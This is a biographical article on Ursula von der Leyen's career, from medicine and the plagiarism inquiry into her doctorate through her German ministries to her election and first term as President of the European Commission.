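# Ursula von der Leyen's career: from physician and German minister to President of the European Commission

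## Medical training and the move into politics, 1980–2005

Ursula von der Leyen (born 8 October 1958) is a German politician and physician who has been President of the European Commission since 1 December 2019. She first held elected office in 2001, in her early forties. She was minister for social affairs in the German state of Lower Saxony from 2003 to 2005, then federal minister for family affairs (2005–2009), labour (2009–2013) and defence (2013–2019). The European Parliament elected her to the Commission presidency in July 2019 and again in July 2024.

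Germany is a federation of sixteen states, each with a parliament, the Landtag, and a government led by a minister-president, or state premier. Lower Saxony is in the north-west, and its capital is Hanover. Von der Leyen belongs to the Christian Democratic Union (CDU), Germany's main centre-right party. In the federal parliament, the Bundestag, the CDU works with its Bavarian sister party, the CSU. The CDU's chief rival for most of her career was the centre-left Social Democratic Party (SPD).

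The European Commission is the EU's executive. It has one member per country and proposes nearly all EU laws. The European Council, made up of the member countries' heads of state or government, sets the EU's general direction and nominates the Commission President. Voters elect the European Parliament every five years. It amends and votes on laws, together with ministers from the national governments, and can accept or reject the European Council's nominee.

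### From economics to medicine

Von der Leyen grew up in Brussels, where her father, the economist Ernst Albrecht, was a civil servant of the European Communities, the forerunner of the EU. He won a seat in Lower Saxony's parliament for the CDU in 1970 and was the state's minister-president from 1976 to 1990. His office disrupted her economics studies, which she began at Göttingen in 1977. The following year, after a warning that the Red Army Faction, a left-wing terrorist group, planned to kidnap her, she went to London under an assumed name and enrolled at the London School of Economics. She also studied in Münster.

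Von der Leyen gave up economics after three years because she wanted "more to do with people", according to Bach's *Ursula von der Leyen (geb. Albrecht)*, a biography from the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, which is close to the CDU. She entered Hannover Medical School in 1980, then passed the state examination and obtained her licence to practise in 1987. She worked as an assistant physician in the school's women's clinic from 1988 to 1992 and received her doctorate in 1991.

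In Germany, a medical licence is separate from a doctorate. The licence follows from the state examination and allows a physician to treat patients. The "Dr. med." is an academic degree that a university awards for a dissertation, and physicians can practise without it. Von der Leyen's 62-page dissertation dealt with relaxation baths in preparation for birth and with the use of C-reactive protein, a substance in the blood that rises with inflammation, to detect infection in pregnant women whose waters had broken early.

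Von der Leyen and her family lived in Stanford, California, from 1992 to 1996, while her husband, also a physician, worked at the university. She sat in on classes as a guest and did market analysis for the administration of the university's hospitals. In October 2015 the newspaper *Welt am Sonntag* quoted a Stanford spokeswoman who objected to the university's name on von der Leyen's CV, since she had never registered for a programme that ended in a certificate. The Local reported that the CV described her as an "auditing guest" at the business school in 1993 and listed a stay at the hospital administration in 1995. Within days the university sent the German government a clarification calling the press reports exaggerated and wrong, according to DW's *Stanford dismisses von der Leyen report* (2015), though her own ministry published the text. Some later coverage accused her of inventing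 a Stanford "residency", which suggests hospital training as a doctor. Her CV did not list such training, and the charge probably came from a loose translation of the German for "stay".

Back in Germany, she moved from clinical work into research. She began a postgraduate course in public health in 1997 and completed the master's degree in 2001. According to Stanford FSI's *Current Challenges of International Security* (2016), she was a research assistant in Hanover's department of epidemiology, social medicine and health system research from 1998 to 2002. The department studied disease across whole populations, the effect of living conditions on health, and the organisation of health care. The last of these was the closest to the work she would soon do in politics.

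### The inquiry into her doctorate

In August 2015 von der Leyen, by then defence minister, heard that volunteers from VroniPlag Wiki were questioning her dissertation, and she asked the medical school to examine it. VroniPlag Wiki is an online group that compares academic theses with their possible sources and publishes the matches. In findings that became public in late September, the group alleged plagiarism on 27 of the 62 pages (43.5% of the pages, but a smaller share of the text). It also listed 23 places where a cited work did not support the claim attached to it.

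Two of Angela Merkel's ministers had already lost their posts over plagiarised theses: Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg, one of von der Leyen's predecessors at defence, in 2011, and the education minister Annette Schavan in 2013. Gerhard Dannemann, a Berlin law professor active in VroniPlag, thought the flaws in von der Leyen's thesis were worse than those in Schavan's and told the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* that it was not a borderline case. Von der Leyen rejected the accusation. In an interview quoted in DW's *Von der Leyen denies plagiarism* (2015), she said internet activists were once again trying to spread doubt about politicians' dissertations.

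The school's commission for good scientific practice spent about five months on the case and consulted outside reviewers, two of them international experts. The Senate, the school's highest academic body, made the final decision. Seven of its professors and two of its research staff members could vote on such matters. On 9 March 2016 it voted seven to one to let her keep the title.

Medizinische Hochschule Hannover published its reasons in *Promotionsüberprüfung* (2016). The school found plagiarism, meaning other people's passages used without correct attribution, but it attributed most of the faults to careless work and rated the great majority as not serious. It found the faults mainly in the introduction and none in the central results. Because the faults were of different kinds, the commission saw no legally relevant systematic deception. The school's president, Christopher Baum, summed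 this up as errors but no misconduct. The commission also investigated and dismissed a separate charge that the underlying study had broken ethical rules.

Debora Weber-Wulff, a computer scientist in Berlin and a long-standing member of VroniPlag, criticized this reasoning in *German Defense Minister to keep doctoral degree* (2016). She pointed out that the marked passages also occurred in the chapter on the medical background and in the discussion. More fundamentally, she rejected the idea that a thesis has a scientific core that can remain sound despite plagiarism elsewhere, because German courts judge a dissertation as a whole. She argued that intent is not part of the definition of plagiarism and can affect only the penalty.

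The case law partly supports her. Schenke reports in *Promotion und Wissenschaftsplagiate*, a 2023 survey of the law, that German administrative courts have regularly rejected the defence that a thesis contains enough substance despite its plagiarism. They have also dismissed nearly every suit against the loss of a doctorate. The clean results section was therefore a weak reason for leniency. But those suits came from people whose universities had already decided to revoke their degrees, so they do not settle what a university must do when it finds no deception. The decision therefore depended on the finding about intent. Hanover inferred from the pattern of the copying that von der Leyen had been careless, whereas Düsseldorf had concluded in Schavan's case that the plagiarism was systematic and intentional.

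That left much to the judgement of the people deciding, and critics doubted that they were independent of her. Her husband was an adjunct professor at the school and ran a clinical trials company affiliated with it. She had helped to found its alumni association, and through that work she knew the head of the commission. The use of external reviewers partly answers this criticism, but the vote itself was internal. Journalists also complained of a lack of transparency, and the school explained its detailed criticism of the thesis in a letter to her. Hanover did act quickly, taking about six months, while German universities typically take six years to respond to VroniPlag's dossiers, according to Times Higher Education's *German universities taking six years to act on plagiarism claims* (2023). Weber-Wulff noted that the group had meanwhile documented overlaps in five more dissertations from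 the same school, none of them by politicians, and hoped those cases would be handled as quickly.

Von der Leyen welcomed the result but conceded that parts of the work "do not meet the standards I set for myself" (The Local, *Med school*). Her licence to practise had never been at issue. Early in 2026, social media posts claimed that the doctorate was 76% plagiarised and invalid. *Von der Leyen Did Not Have Her Doctorate Revoked* (Đuranović, 2026) rightly rated this as disinformation, but its headline wrongly claims that nobody had established plagiarism, when the medical school had done so.

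### Sehnde, Hanover, Berlin

Von der Leyen joined the CDU in 1990, the year the Social Democrat Gerhard Schröder, later federal chancellor, defeated her father in Lower Saxony. Bach presents her decision to join as a response to her father's defeat. For years her political work was unpaid and mostly out of public view. After her time in California, she sat on the state party's expert committee on social policy and then on its physicians' committee. In 2001 she won a seat on the council of Sehnde, a small town near Hanover, where she led the CDU group and became deputy mayor. She also entered the assembly of the Hanover region.

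Less than two years later she became a state minister, thanks to Christian Wulff. Wulff led the CDU in Lower Saxony, which had been in opposition since Albrecht's defeat, and before the state election of February 2003 he put her in his "team for the future", a group of prospective ministers. She campaigned on child care and on making it easier to combine family and career. She also stood for the Landtag in Lehrte, a constituency that her father and, more recently, Schröder had represented. She won the seat, but the CDU's share of the vote was lower in Lehrte (44.2%) than across the state (48.3%), so the result is weak evidence of a personal following. On 4 March 2003, her first day in the new parliament, she took office as minister for social affairs, women, family and health.

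The post gave her broad responsibilities but little money. Wulff had promised a complete overhaul of the state's finances, which included the social affairs budget. Her ministry began to privatise state-owned hospitals. She still started one programme of her own, which from 2003 encouraged housing for several generations under one roof. The end of the allowance for blind people drew more anger than any other measure.

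Lower Saxony introduced its allowance for blind people in 1963. It was a monthly payment towards the extra costs of blindness, regardless of the recipient's income or savings. The state government abolished it from 1 January 2005. Von der Leyen argued that the state had to save money and that targeted cuts would preserve the social safety net as a whole. The allowance was meant to offset costs that blind people bear at any income, rather than relieve poverty, and a means test does not measure those costs. Still, because it also went to well-off people, it could seem dispensable when the budget was strained.

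Blind people and welfare groups demonstrated in Hanover in 2004 and then campaigned for a popular initiative, the procedure by which citizens can put a bill before the state parliament. They largely succeeded, and the state restored the allowance at a lower level, according to *Rückblicke Einblicke Ausblicke*, a history by the blind association Blinden- und Sehbehindertenverband Niedersachsen. From January 2007, recipients up to the age of 25 received €300 a month and older ones €220, according to a bill before the Landtag Niedersachsen. The rate rose to €320 in 2009, according to the district authority, Landkreis Lüneburg. The full cut, which von der Leyen had defended, thus lasted two years, and she had left for Berlin by the time the state reversed it.

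Von der Leyen entered federal politics through Angela Merkel, who led the CDU in opposition. In 2003 Merkel wanted an alternative to Agenda 2010, the labour-market and welfare reforms that Chancellor Schröder was pushing through. She gave the task to a commission under the former federal president Roman Herzog, and von der Leyen was one of its members. The commission's boldest proposal was to charge each insured person the same monthly premium for health insurance. Contributions in Germany rose with wages, up to a ceiling, and employers paid part of them, so higher medical costs also raised the cost of labour. The commission wanted to break this link. Under the version that the CDU adopted at its Leipzig conference in December 2003, taxpayers would subsidise those who could not afford the premium.

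Supporters of the flat health premium argued that it would relieve employment of a growing burden and move redistribution into the tax system. Opponents objected that a cleaner and a company director would pay the same premium, and that fairness would then depend on a subsidy any later government could reduce. The CDU and the CSU argued about it through 2004. Von der Leyen, who had been a state minister for a year, publicly sided with Merkel, the CDU leader. The flat premium never replaced wage-based contributions, but the dispute gave von der Leyen a national role alongside Merkel.

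She was also becoming known in her own right, as newspapers took an interest in a minister with seven children. She used the interviews to talk about Germany's low birth rate and the obstacles facing working mothers, and argued that the social security systems were affordable only if there were children. In December 2004 the CDU elected her to its national executive with 94.1% of the vote, the best result of any candidate. Wulff and Merkel had helped her advance, but the result showed that she had strong support of her own in the party. In the spring of 2005 she took charge of a new CDU committee on parents, children and careers. When Schröder brought the federal election forward to September, Merkel named her to the campaign team for family and health policy.

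The election left neither camp with a majority, and the CDU and CSU negotiated a coalition with the SPD. Von der Leyen led the talks on family policy for her side, opposite Renate Schmidt, the SPD minister she would soon replace. On 22 November 2005 she joined Merkel's first cabinet as minister for family affairs. She had no seat in the Bundestag, which German ministers do not need, and first stood for one in 2009.

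## Three German federal ministries, 2005–2019

### Family affairs, 2005–2009

When von der Leyen took over the family ministry, Germany had one of the lowest birth rates in Europe, and women with degrees had the fewest children. The state's main benefit for new parents, the child-rearing allowance (Erziehungsgeld), paid €300 a month for up to two years, or €450 for one year, and only to families below an income limit. A couple with two salaries could therefore lose one and get almost nothing in return. According to the family ministry's first review of the replacement benefit, the *Elterngeldbericht* (BMFSFJ, 2008), middle-income families under the old system were left with about 70% of their previous household income after a birth, and high-income families with about 60%.

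The replacement was the parental allowance (Elterngeld), which applied to children born from 1 January 2007. Von der Leyen's Social Democratic predecessor, Renate Schmidt, had already proposed an earnings-related benefit on the Swedish model. Von der Leyen's achievement was getting her own party to accept it.

The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Einführung des Elterngeldes* (2006) set the allowance at 67% of the parent's average monthly net earnings in the twelve months before the birth, with a floor of €300 and a cap of €1,800. A mother who had earned €2,000 net received €1,340 a month, less any maternity pay for the weeks after the birth. For parents who had earned less than €1,000, the percentage rose by 0.1 points for every €2 below that, so someone who had earned €600 received 87%, or €522. A couple could share twelve months of the allowance, plus two more if a parent's earnings fell for at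 least two months. Neither parent could draw more than twelve months, so most couples got the full fourteen only if both took leave, though single parents could claim all fourteen.

Bach calls the allowance means-tested, but the 2006 law contained no such test. The amount rose with the recipient's own previous earnings, so a well-paid parent received more than a poor one, which was the main social objection to it. A mother without a job could draw €7,200 over two years under the old system and €3,600 under the new one. The ministry replied that the allowance was compensation for the earnings a parent gave up, not a guaranteed minimum income. At first, parents on basic unemployment benefit could keep the €300 on top of it. From 2011, when von der Leyen was labour minister, the government counted this money against their benefit unless they had worked before the birth.

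*Can financial incentives reduce the baby gap?* (2018), by the economist Anna Raute, examined whether the allowance led to more births. The reform gave a great deal to some women and nothing to others, so Raute compared how their births changed between 2004–2006, before the reform, and 2008–2012, after it. She used pension insurance records covering more than 80,000 women aged 21 to 44. Births rose most among the women who gained most, as expected if the money mattered. The yearly probability of having a child rose by up to 1.15 percentage points, or 23%, for graduates relative to women with only a school education, and by 16% for women with net earnings of at least €5,850 a year relative to those who earned less. Monthly births also jumped by almost 4% nine months after the reform.

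These estimates assume that, without the reform, the two groups' birth rates would have kept moving in parallel, as they had before 2007. The records also exclude civil servants, including many teachers, and most self-employed women. Raute found a strong effect among women aged 35 to 44, who had little time left to postpone a birth, which makes it less likely that the reform merely brought births forward.

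A second study, *Parental Leave Benefit and Differential Fertility Responses* (2015), looked at women who already had a baby when the rules changed. It found that mothers who only just came under the new rules initially put off having another child, then began to catch up by the end of the third year. The poorest mothers, who had lost money, did not catch up. The two results are compatible, since Raute measured the effect of money that a woman could expect for a future child. Together they suggest that the reform had a clearer effect on who had children than on the total number born. Germany's fertility rate rose from about 1.3 children per woman in 2006 to almost 1.6 in 2016, partly because of immigration, but fell back to 1.35 by 2024.

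The change in fathers' behaviour is easier to see. Towards the end of the old benefit, only 3% of fathers drew it, according to the WSI, a research institute close to the trade unions. Destatis, the federal statistical office, reported in *Elterngeld* (2008) that fathers made 103,000 of the 752,000 successful applications for children born in 2007, or 14%. It later counted the children whose fathers drew the allowance at any point. Their share rose from 21.2% of those born in 2008 to 46.3% in the early 2020s, according to *Väterbeteiligung beim Elterngeld* (2025).

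Most of these fathers took little more than the two months that the family would otherwise have lost. As more fathers took part, their average fell from 3.7 months to 3.3. Fathers made up only 25.9% of all recipients in 2025, according to the Statistisches Landesamt des Freistaates Sachsen's *Bundesweit höchster Väteranteil beim Elterngeld 2025 in Sachsen* (2026), because nearly all mothers draw the allowance, and for much longer. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the parliament's research service, noted in *Zu Bilanz und Reform des Elterngeldes* (2025) that more mothers had gone out to work since the reform but that, according to evaluations, it had also entrenched part-time work among women. The allowance's floor and cap had not changed since 2007, although prices had risen by a third.

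The two extra months drew most of the opposition within the CDU and CSU. Conservatives thought the state should not tell couples how to divide the care of a baby, and Peter Ramsauer, who led the CSU members of the Bundestag, mocked the idea as a traineeship in nappy-changing. Von der Leyen answered that the months were an "offer" that nobody had to accept. This was accurate, but couples who declined it lost two months of payments.

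Von der Leyen next sought to expand nursery care. Parents who wanted to return to work after a year needed childcare, and western Germany had few nursery places for children that young. Municipalities and charities run nurseries under state law, so the federal government had to negotiate. At a summit in April 2007, the federal government, the states and the municipalities agreed to offer places for 35% of children under three by August 2013, which then meant about 750,000 places. The childcare law of December 2008 committed €4 billion of federal money up to 2013 and created a legal right to a place from a child's first birthday, effective 1 August 2013.

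Walter Mixa, the Catholic bishop of Augsburg, accused von der Leyen of reducing women to "birthing machines". Merkel and Norbert Lammert, the CDU president of the Bundestag, defended her. Von der Leyen argued that parents had no real choice between home and work while nursery places were so scarce. In return, the CSU secured a provision in the same law for a payment to parents who did not use a public nursery place, which von der Leyen had called a disaster for education. The payment began in August 2013, and the Federal Constitutional Court struck it down in 2015 because the federal government had no power to introduce it.

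The country missed the target. In March 2013, five months before the deadline, 29.3% of children under three were in day care, according to the federal and state statistical offices' *Kindertagesbetreuung regional 2013* (2013). The figure was 49.8% in the east, where East Germany had left a dense network of nurseries, and 24.2% in the west. These statistics count children in care rather than places, so they somewhat understate what was available by August. But demand had also risen. In a 2012 survey cited in the federal government's *Vierter Zwischenbericht zur Evaluation des Kinderförderungsgesetzes* (2013), 39.4% of parents wanted a place. The share of children under three in day care reached 35.0% only in March 2020, according to Destatis' *Percentage of children under three in childcare has risen to 35.0%* (2020).

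Even so, the number of under-threes in care had doubled from 286,000 in 2006 to 596,000 in 2013. The legal right probably mattered more in the long run than the percentage, since parents could sue a municipality over it. In 2016 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that they could also claim lost earnings if the municipality was at fault for the missing place.

In 2009, her last year at the ministry, von der Leyen pushed for a law to block websites with images of child abuse, which brought her into conflict with internet activists.

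### Labour and social affairs, 2009–2013

After the September 2009 election, Merkel formed a coalition with the Free Democrats (FDP), a pro-business liberal party. Von der Leyen, who had led the coalition talks on health for her side, returned to the family ministry. She moved to the labour ministry on 30 November, when its minister, Franz Josef Jung, resigned over his previous conduct as defence minister. DW's *Back to Brussels* (2019) wrongly describes her as health minister in this cabinet.

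Ten weeks later the Federal Constitutional Court gave her an urgent task. On 9 February 2010 it ruled on Hartz IV, the basic benefit for long-term unemployed people and their families, which then paid a single adult €359 a month. The court held that the constitution's protection of human dignity gives people a right to a minimum income that covers physical needs and some participation in social life. It objected to how the government had calculated the existing rates, though it did not find them obviously too low. Children's rates, for instance, were a percentage of the adult rate, and nobody had worked out what a child needs for school. The court gave the legislature until the end of the year to produce a proper calculation.

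Von der Leyen raised the adult rate by €5 and gave children most of their additional help in kind. Her education package paid towards school lunches, class trips, tutoring and school supplies, and provided €10 a month for a sports club or music lessons. About 2.5 million children qualified. The opposition blocked the bill in the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments. It let the reform through on 25 February 2011, after the government agreed to fund school social workers and include low-earning families on housing benefit.

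Welfare groups accused the ministry of choosing its method to keep the increase small. The ministry had removed alcohol and tobacco from the calculation and based the single adult's rate on the poorest 15% of households instead of the poorest 20%. Von der Leyen replied that the court had asked for a transparent method, not a higher sum. She was right about the ruling. In July 2014 the court accepted the new rates as still constitutional, but told the legislature to monitor certain costs, such as electricity.

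She argued that help in kind would reach the child, whereas parents might spend cash on something else. Critics thought this showed distrust of poor parents, and they predicted a great deal of paperwork. They were right about the paperwork, since families had to apply for each item separately. After a year, the associations of towns and districts estimated that only a little over half of those entitled had claimed anything. A higher monthly rate would have reached every family automatically, but nobody could have known how much of it parents spent on activities such as music lessons.

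Von der Leyen's campaign for a women's quota set her against her own government. Large German companies have an executive board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints and oversees it. At the start of 2011, women held about 3% of executive seats and about a tenth of supervisory seats in the 200 largest companies. A voluntary agreement of 2001 had changed little, and von der Leyen called for a statutory quota of 30% on both boards. The FDP opposed a statutory quota, and Merkel ruled it out. Kristina Schröder, von der Leyen's successor as family minister, was also opposed and wanted companies to set their own targets.

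In April 2013, the Bundestag voted on an opposition bill that would have reserved 20% of supervisory board seats for women from 2018 and 40% from 2023. Several CDU women were ready to support it, and von der Leyen let colleagues believe that she might join them, which would have made it hard for her to stay in the cabinet. Three days before the vote, the CDU leadership settled the dispute by promising to include a fixed quota of 30% from 2020 in its election manifesto. Von der Leyen then voted against the bill, and it failed.

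The Social Democrats called this a surrender, and some in her own party called it blackmail. At first she gained only a manifesto promise, but that promise made it hard for the CDU to resist a quota when it next negotiated with the SPD. A 2015 law imposed a 30% quota on the supervisory boards of about a hundred large companies from 2016, four years earlier than the manifesto had offered. The quota did not cover executive boards, which von der Leyen had also wanted to include.

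She had less success with pensions. In 2012 she proposed topping up the pensions of long-serving low earners to as much as €850 a month, but the FDP and much of the CDU rejected the plan. That coalition also did not adopt her proposal for a minimum wage negotiated by employers and unions. The next coalition introduced a statutory minimum wage of €8.50 an hour.

These disputes help to explain why she never became the obvious heir to Merkel. When Horst Köhler unexpectedly resigned on 31 May 2010 as federal president, Germany's largely ceremonial head of state, newspapers treated von der Leyen as the favourite to succeed him. Three days later the coalition chose Christian Wulff, the state premier who had given her her first ministry. According to press reports, Merkel had preferred von der Leyen, but conservative state premiers rejected her. The party elected her a deputy leader that November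 with 85% of the vote, but her share fell to 69% in 2012, after two years of arguments about quotas and pensions.

### Defence, 2013–2019

On 17 December 2013 von der Leyen became the first woman to head the defence ministry, which had damaged the careers of several predecessors. Germany had suspended conscription in 2011, so the armed forces, the Bundeswehr, had to compete with civilian employers for recruits. She promised to make the Bundeswehr "one of the most attractive employers in Germany". Her measures drew on her experience in family policy and included more child care, part-time service and, from 2016, a regular 41-hour week outside operations and exercises. Harald Kujat, a former head of the Bundeswehr, objected that soldiers needed good equipment above all.

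In February 2014 von der Leyen refused to approve the defence ministry's reports on its largest arms projects and removed two senior officials, including the head of the armaments department. She hired Katrin Suder, a director at the consultancy McKinsey, as state secretary, the rank directly below the minister, to reorganise procurement. Outside experts led by the auditing firm KPMG examined nine projects worth more than €50 billion and in October listed 140 problems and risks, including weak contracts, late deliveries and poor project management.

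That September the ministry had also told the Bundestag's defence committee that 42 of its 109 Eurofighters, the air force's main combat jet, were ready for use. Some of the others were at the manufacturer for upgrades, which is normal, but many of the 74 jets with the squadrons were also out of action, often for lack of spare parts. Von der Leyen admitted that Germany could not at that time provide the aircraft it had committed to NATO for a crisis. Three years later the ministry reported that an average of 39 out of 128 Eurofighters were ready.

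She needed more money, and Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 made it easier to get. Bach puts the arms projects that the Bundestag approved between 2014 and 2018 at about €32 billion, against €6 billion in the previous parliamentary term, and attributes the increase largely to the changed threats rather than to the minister. The defence white paper that set out the new policy appeared in July 2016. (Bach dates it to July 2013, when von der Leyen was still at the labour ministry.)

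In January 2016 von der Leyen announced that the Bundeswehr needed €130 billion for equipment by 2030. This was a statement of need, since no parliament can bind its successors to fund a fifteen-year plan. The annual defence budget rose from about €32 billion in 2014 to €43 billion in 2019, but remained below 1.4% of national income, while NATO's guideline was 2%. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the head of the German army, Alfons Mais, wrote that his force was "more or less bare", and the Bundestag created a special fund of €100 billion. Von der Leyen had left the ministry more than two years earlier, and the neglect had begun long before she arrived. The budget increases had slowed the decline but had not ended the shortages.

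The Bundeswehr also missed its recruitment target. Von der Leyen abolished the ceiling of 185,000 soldiers in 2016 and in February 2017 set a goal of 198,000 by 2024. The Bundeswehr had shrunk to about 177,000 soldiers in 2016. It grew to roughly 182,000 by the time she left and had about 181,000 at the end of 2024. She had stopped the long reduction, as she claimed, but in a strong labour market better working conditions did not attract enough people for substantial growth, and many recruits left within their first months.

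In April 2017 police arrested a first lieutenant who had registered as a Syrian refugee under a false name and whom prosecutors suspected of planning an attack. (Bach calls him a lieutenant colonel; the German titles, Oberleutnant and Oberstleutnant, look alike.) Investigators found memorabilia of the Wehrmacht, the Nazi-era army, in his barracks. Von der Leyen ordered a search of all barracks and said on television that the Bundeswehr had an "attitude problem" and "weak leadership at various levels".

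Many soldiers took this as an attack on all of them by a minister who had been in charge for more than three years. Within days she told a meeting of generals that she regretted not first acknowledging the good service of the great majority. But her criticism had some basis in the case itself. In 2014 a French military academy had rejected the officer's master's thesis for its racist content, and his German superiors had let him write another and continue his career. In 2022 a Frankfurt court sentenced him to five and a half years in prison for preparing a serious act of violence. Von der Leyen set up a separate military command for cyber defence in 2017. In March 2018 she signed new rules on military tradition, the first since 1982, under which soldiers were to look for models chiefly in the Bundeswehr's own history.

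Her last scandal came from her attempt to fix procurement. The ministry had hired many consultants, especially for information technology. In 2018 the Federal Court of Audit, which checks government spending, found that the ministry had often failed to justify hiring them or had awarded contracts without proper competition. Some of the consultants had personal ties to senior ministry officials. Von der Leyen admitted mistakes in the contracts but defended the use of outside experts, because the ministry lacked the skills to modernise alone. In January 2019 the defence committee turned itself into a committee of inquiry, which gave it the power to summon witnesses and demand documents.

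The committee also wanted the data on von der Leyen's official mobile phones. In December 2019 it learned that the ministry had wiped one of them in August, a few weeks after she had resigned to go to Brussels. Text messages were also missing from a second phone. The opposition suspected that somebody had destroyed evidence. Without the messages, the committee could not determine whether she had known about the irregular contracts.

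Von der Leyen had brought in outside consultants because she did not trust the ministry to manage its contracts. She testified in February 2020, and that summer the committee split along party lines. The coalition majority of CDU, CSU and SPD accepted that the ministry had broken procurement rules in its contracts with the consultants but found no proof of personal wrongdoing by the minister. In a joint dissent, the Greens, the Left and the FDP accused the ministry's leadership of a "complete failure" in its dealings with consultants and held von der Leyen politically responsible. The two sides disagreed less about the facts than about the standard for judging the minister.

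## How she was elected Commission President in 2019 and 2024

The European Council nominated von der Leyen for the Commission presidency on 2 July 2019, while the Bundestag's inquiry into the defence ministry's consultants was still gathering evidence. She had not stood in the European election five weeks earlier, and no party had named her as its candidate for the post.

### The procedure

Under the EU treaties, the European Council nominates a candidate, "taking into account" the result of the European election. At least 72% of the member countries, with at least 65% of the EU's population, must be in favour. That meant 21 of 28 countries in 2019 and 20 of 27 in 2024, after Britain had left.

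Parliament then votes on the nominee by secret ballot. The nominee needs votes from more than half of all sitting members, so staying away or abstaining has the same effect as voting against. If the nominee fails, the European Council has a month to propose someone else.

Each of the other governments then proposes a member of the College of Commissioners, and the President-elect decides who gets which field. Parliament's legal affairs committee checks the nominees' financial interests, and the committees responsible for each field question the nominee for about three hours. Parliament cannot formally reject an individual commissioner, but it can threaten to vote down the whole College, so governments usually replace a nominee whom a committee has turned down. The vote on the College is public and requires only a majority of the votes cast. The European Council then appoints the Commission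 for five years.

### 2019: a nominee from outside the campaign

European parties first campaigned with lead candidates in 2014, when Jean-Claude Juncker, the candidate of the European People's Party (EPP), became President. In 2019 the EPP chose Manfred Weber, the Bavarian leader of its group in Parliament, and the Socialists chose Frans Timmermans, a Dutch vice-president of the Commission. The liberals disliked the system and named a team instead of a single candidate. Its best-known member was Margrethe Vestager, the Danish competition commissioner.

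The EPP came first, but its 182 members and the Socialists' 153 no longer made a majority of Parliament. A President therefore needed support from at least three groups, and none of the lead candidates could get it. French President Emmanuel Macron, the Socialists and the liberals opposed Weber, objecting that he had never held government office. At the G20 summit in Osaka at the end of June, Macron, Merkel and several other leaders worked out a plan to give the presidency to Timmermans. Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia rejected him, chiefly because he had supported quotas for distributing refugees. Italy and Croatia also opposed him.

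The leaders met in Brussels from 30 June to 2 July and turned to von der Leyen after several other candidates had failed. Press accounts credited Macron with suggesting her. She suited most of the governments that had blocked someone else, because the EPP kept the presidency and the eastern governments avoided Timmermans. The other top posts went to a Belgian liberal, a Spanish socialist and, at the European Central Bank, Christine Lagarde of France.

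Twenty-seven leaders voted for her, and only Merkel, her own head of government, abstained. Merkel's coalition partner, the SPD, objected to the dropping of the lead candidates and to von der Leyen's record at the defence ministry, and German governments customarily abstain in Brussels when the coalition parties disagree.

Von der Leyen had two weeks to win over Parliament. She promised the Socialists a legal framework for fair minimum wages and an EU scheme to support national unemployment insurance in a crisis. Timmermans and Vestager would be senior vice-presidents of equal rank. She also promised the liberals a conference on the future of Europe and closer monitoring of the rule of law. She offered to write climate neutrality by 2050 into law, but this did not win over the Greens. She also promised to propose legislation on artificial intelligence within 100 days and to respond with a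 bill whenever a majority of Parliament's members asked for one. On the eve of the vote, she announced that she would resign as defence minister whatever the result.

Parliament elected von der Leyen on 16 July 2019 with 383 votes. She needed 374, a majority of the 747 sitting members. Another 327 members voted against, 22 abstained and one cast an invalid vote, according to EACCNY's *European Parliament elects Ursula von der Leyen as first female Commission President* (2019). Her nine-vote margin over the threshold was much narrower than the 56-vote gap between votes for and against.

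The ballot was secret, so nobody can say exactly who elected her. The three groups that had promised support (the EPP, the Socialists and the liberals) had 443 members between them, so at least 60 must have withheld their votes. The true number was probably closer to 100, since Poland's governing party, Law and Justice, and Italy's Five Star Movement, with 40 members between them, had also declared for her. Without their votes she would probably have fallen short. The 16 German Social Democrats had announced that they would vote against her.

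Critics argued that the leaders had devalued the election. Parties had told voters that their choice would help decide who led the Commission, and the post then went to someone whose programme no voter had seen. The leaders' defenders replied that the treaty obliges them to consider the election result, that they had done so by choosing someone from the largest party, and that Parliament could have refused her. The defenders were right about the law, and Parliament had weakened its own case because its groups never united behind Weber, Timmermans or Vestager. But this does not answer the complaint about the campaign, because voters who cared about the Commission presidency had no way to judge her in May. Von der Leyen promised to improve the system, but the EU adopted no binding rule on lead candidates before the next election.

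The College took office on 1 December instead of 1 November because three nominees had to be replaced. The legal affairs committee rejected the Romanian and Hungarian nominees over conflicts of interest, and the committees that questioned the French nominee, Sylvie Goulard, also rejected her. Parliament approved the College on 27 November by 461 votes to 157, with 89 abstentions. The Greens, who had opposed von der Leyen in July, abstained.

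### The first term and the Pfizer messages

The pandemic reached Europe three months after she took office. The Commission negotiated vaccine contracts for all member countries, so that small and poor ones got doses on the same terms as large ones. Deliveries were slow at first, and in early 2021 the EU lagged well behind Britain and the United States, but by the end of August 70% of its adults were fully vaccinated. In July 2020 the member countries also agreed on a €750 billion recovery fund, for which the Commission borrowed on behalf of the whole EU on a larger scale than ever before.

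Her climate programme, the European Green Deal, produced a law that requires climate neutrality by 2050 and a 55% cut in emissions from 1990 levels by 2030. She retreated on parts of the programme in early 2024, when farmers' protests led her to withdraw a bill to halve the use of pesticides. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Commission drew up rounds of sanctions and recommended that Ukraine become a candidate for EU membership. EU leaders agreed to the recommendation within a week.

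The vaccine purchases also led to the longest dispute of her presidency. In April 2021 *The New York Times* reported that she had exchanged calls and text messages with Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, for a month while the EU was negotiating its largest vaccine contract. The contract, signed in May, covered 900 million doses, with an option to buy 900 million more. When journalists requested the messages under the EU's law on access to documents, the Commission said it had none. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, found that officials had not asked von der Leyen's office to look for text messages.

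*The New York Times* sued, and on 14 May 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's refusal to release the messages. The judges held that when there is credible evidence that documents existed, an institution cannot simply say it does not have them, but must explain what happened to them. The Commission had not made clear whether anyone had deleted the messages or whether von der Leyen had changed her phone. The court did not order the messages' release, nor did it examine whether they had influenced the price or the terms. The Commission later said that von der Leyen's chief of staff had read the messages in 2021 and had judged them too unimportant to register, and that it no longer had them.

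The ruling therefore established a failure of record-keeping. It is not evidence of corruption, but without the missing messages, von der Leyen lacks the best means of refuting the suspicion. The defence ministry had left her in a similar position when it wiped her phone in 2019.

### 2024: the lead candidate

Unlike in 2019, she campaigned for the job. The EPP made her its lead candidate at a congress in Bucharest on 7 March 2024, by 400 votes to 89, with nobody standing against her. She did not run for a seat in Parliament, so her name was not on any ballot paper in the June election, but voters knew she was the EPP's candidate for Commission President.

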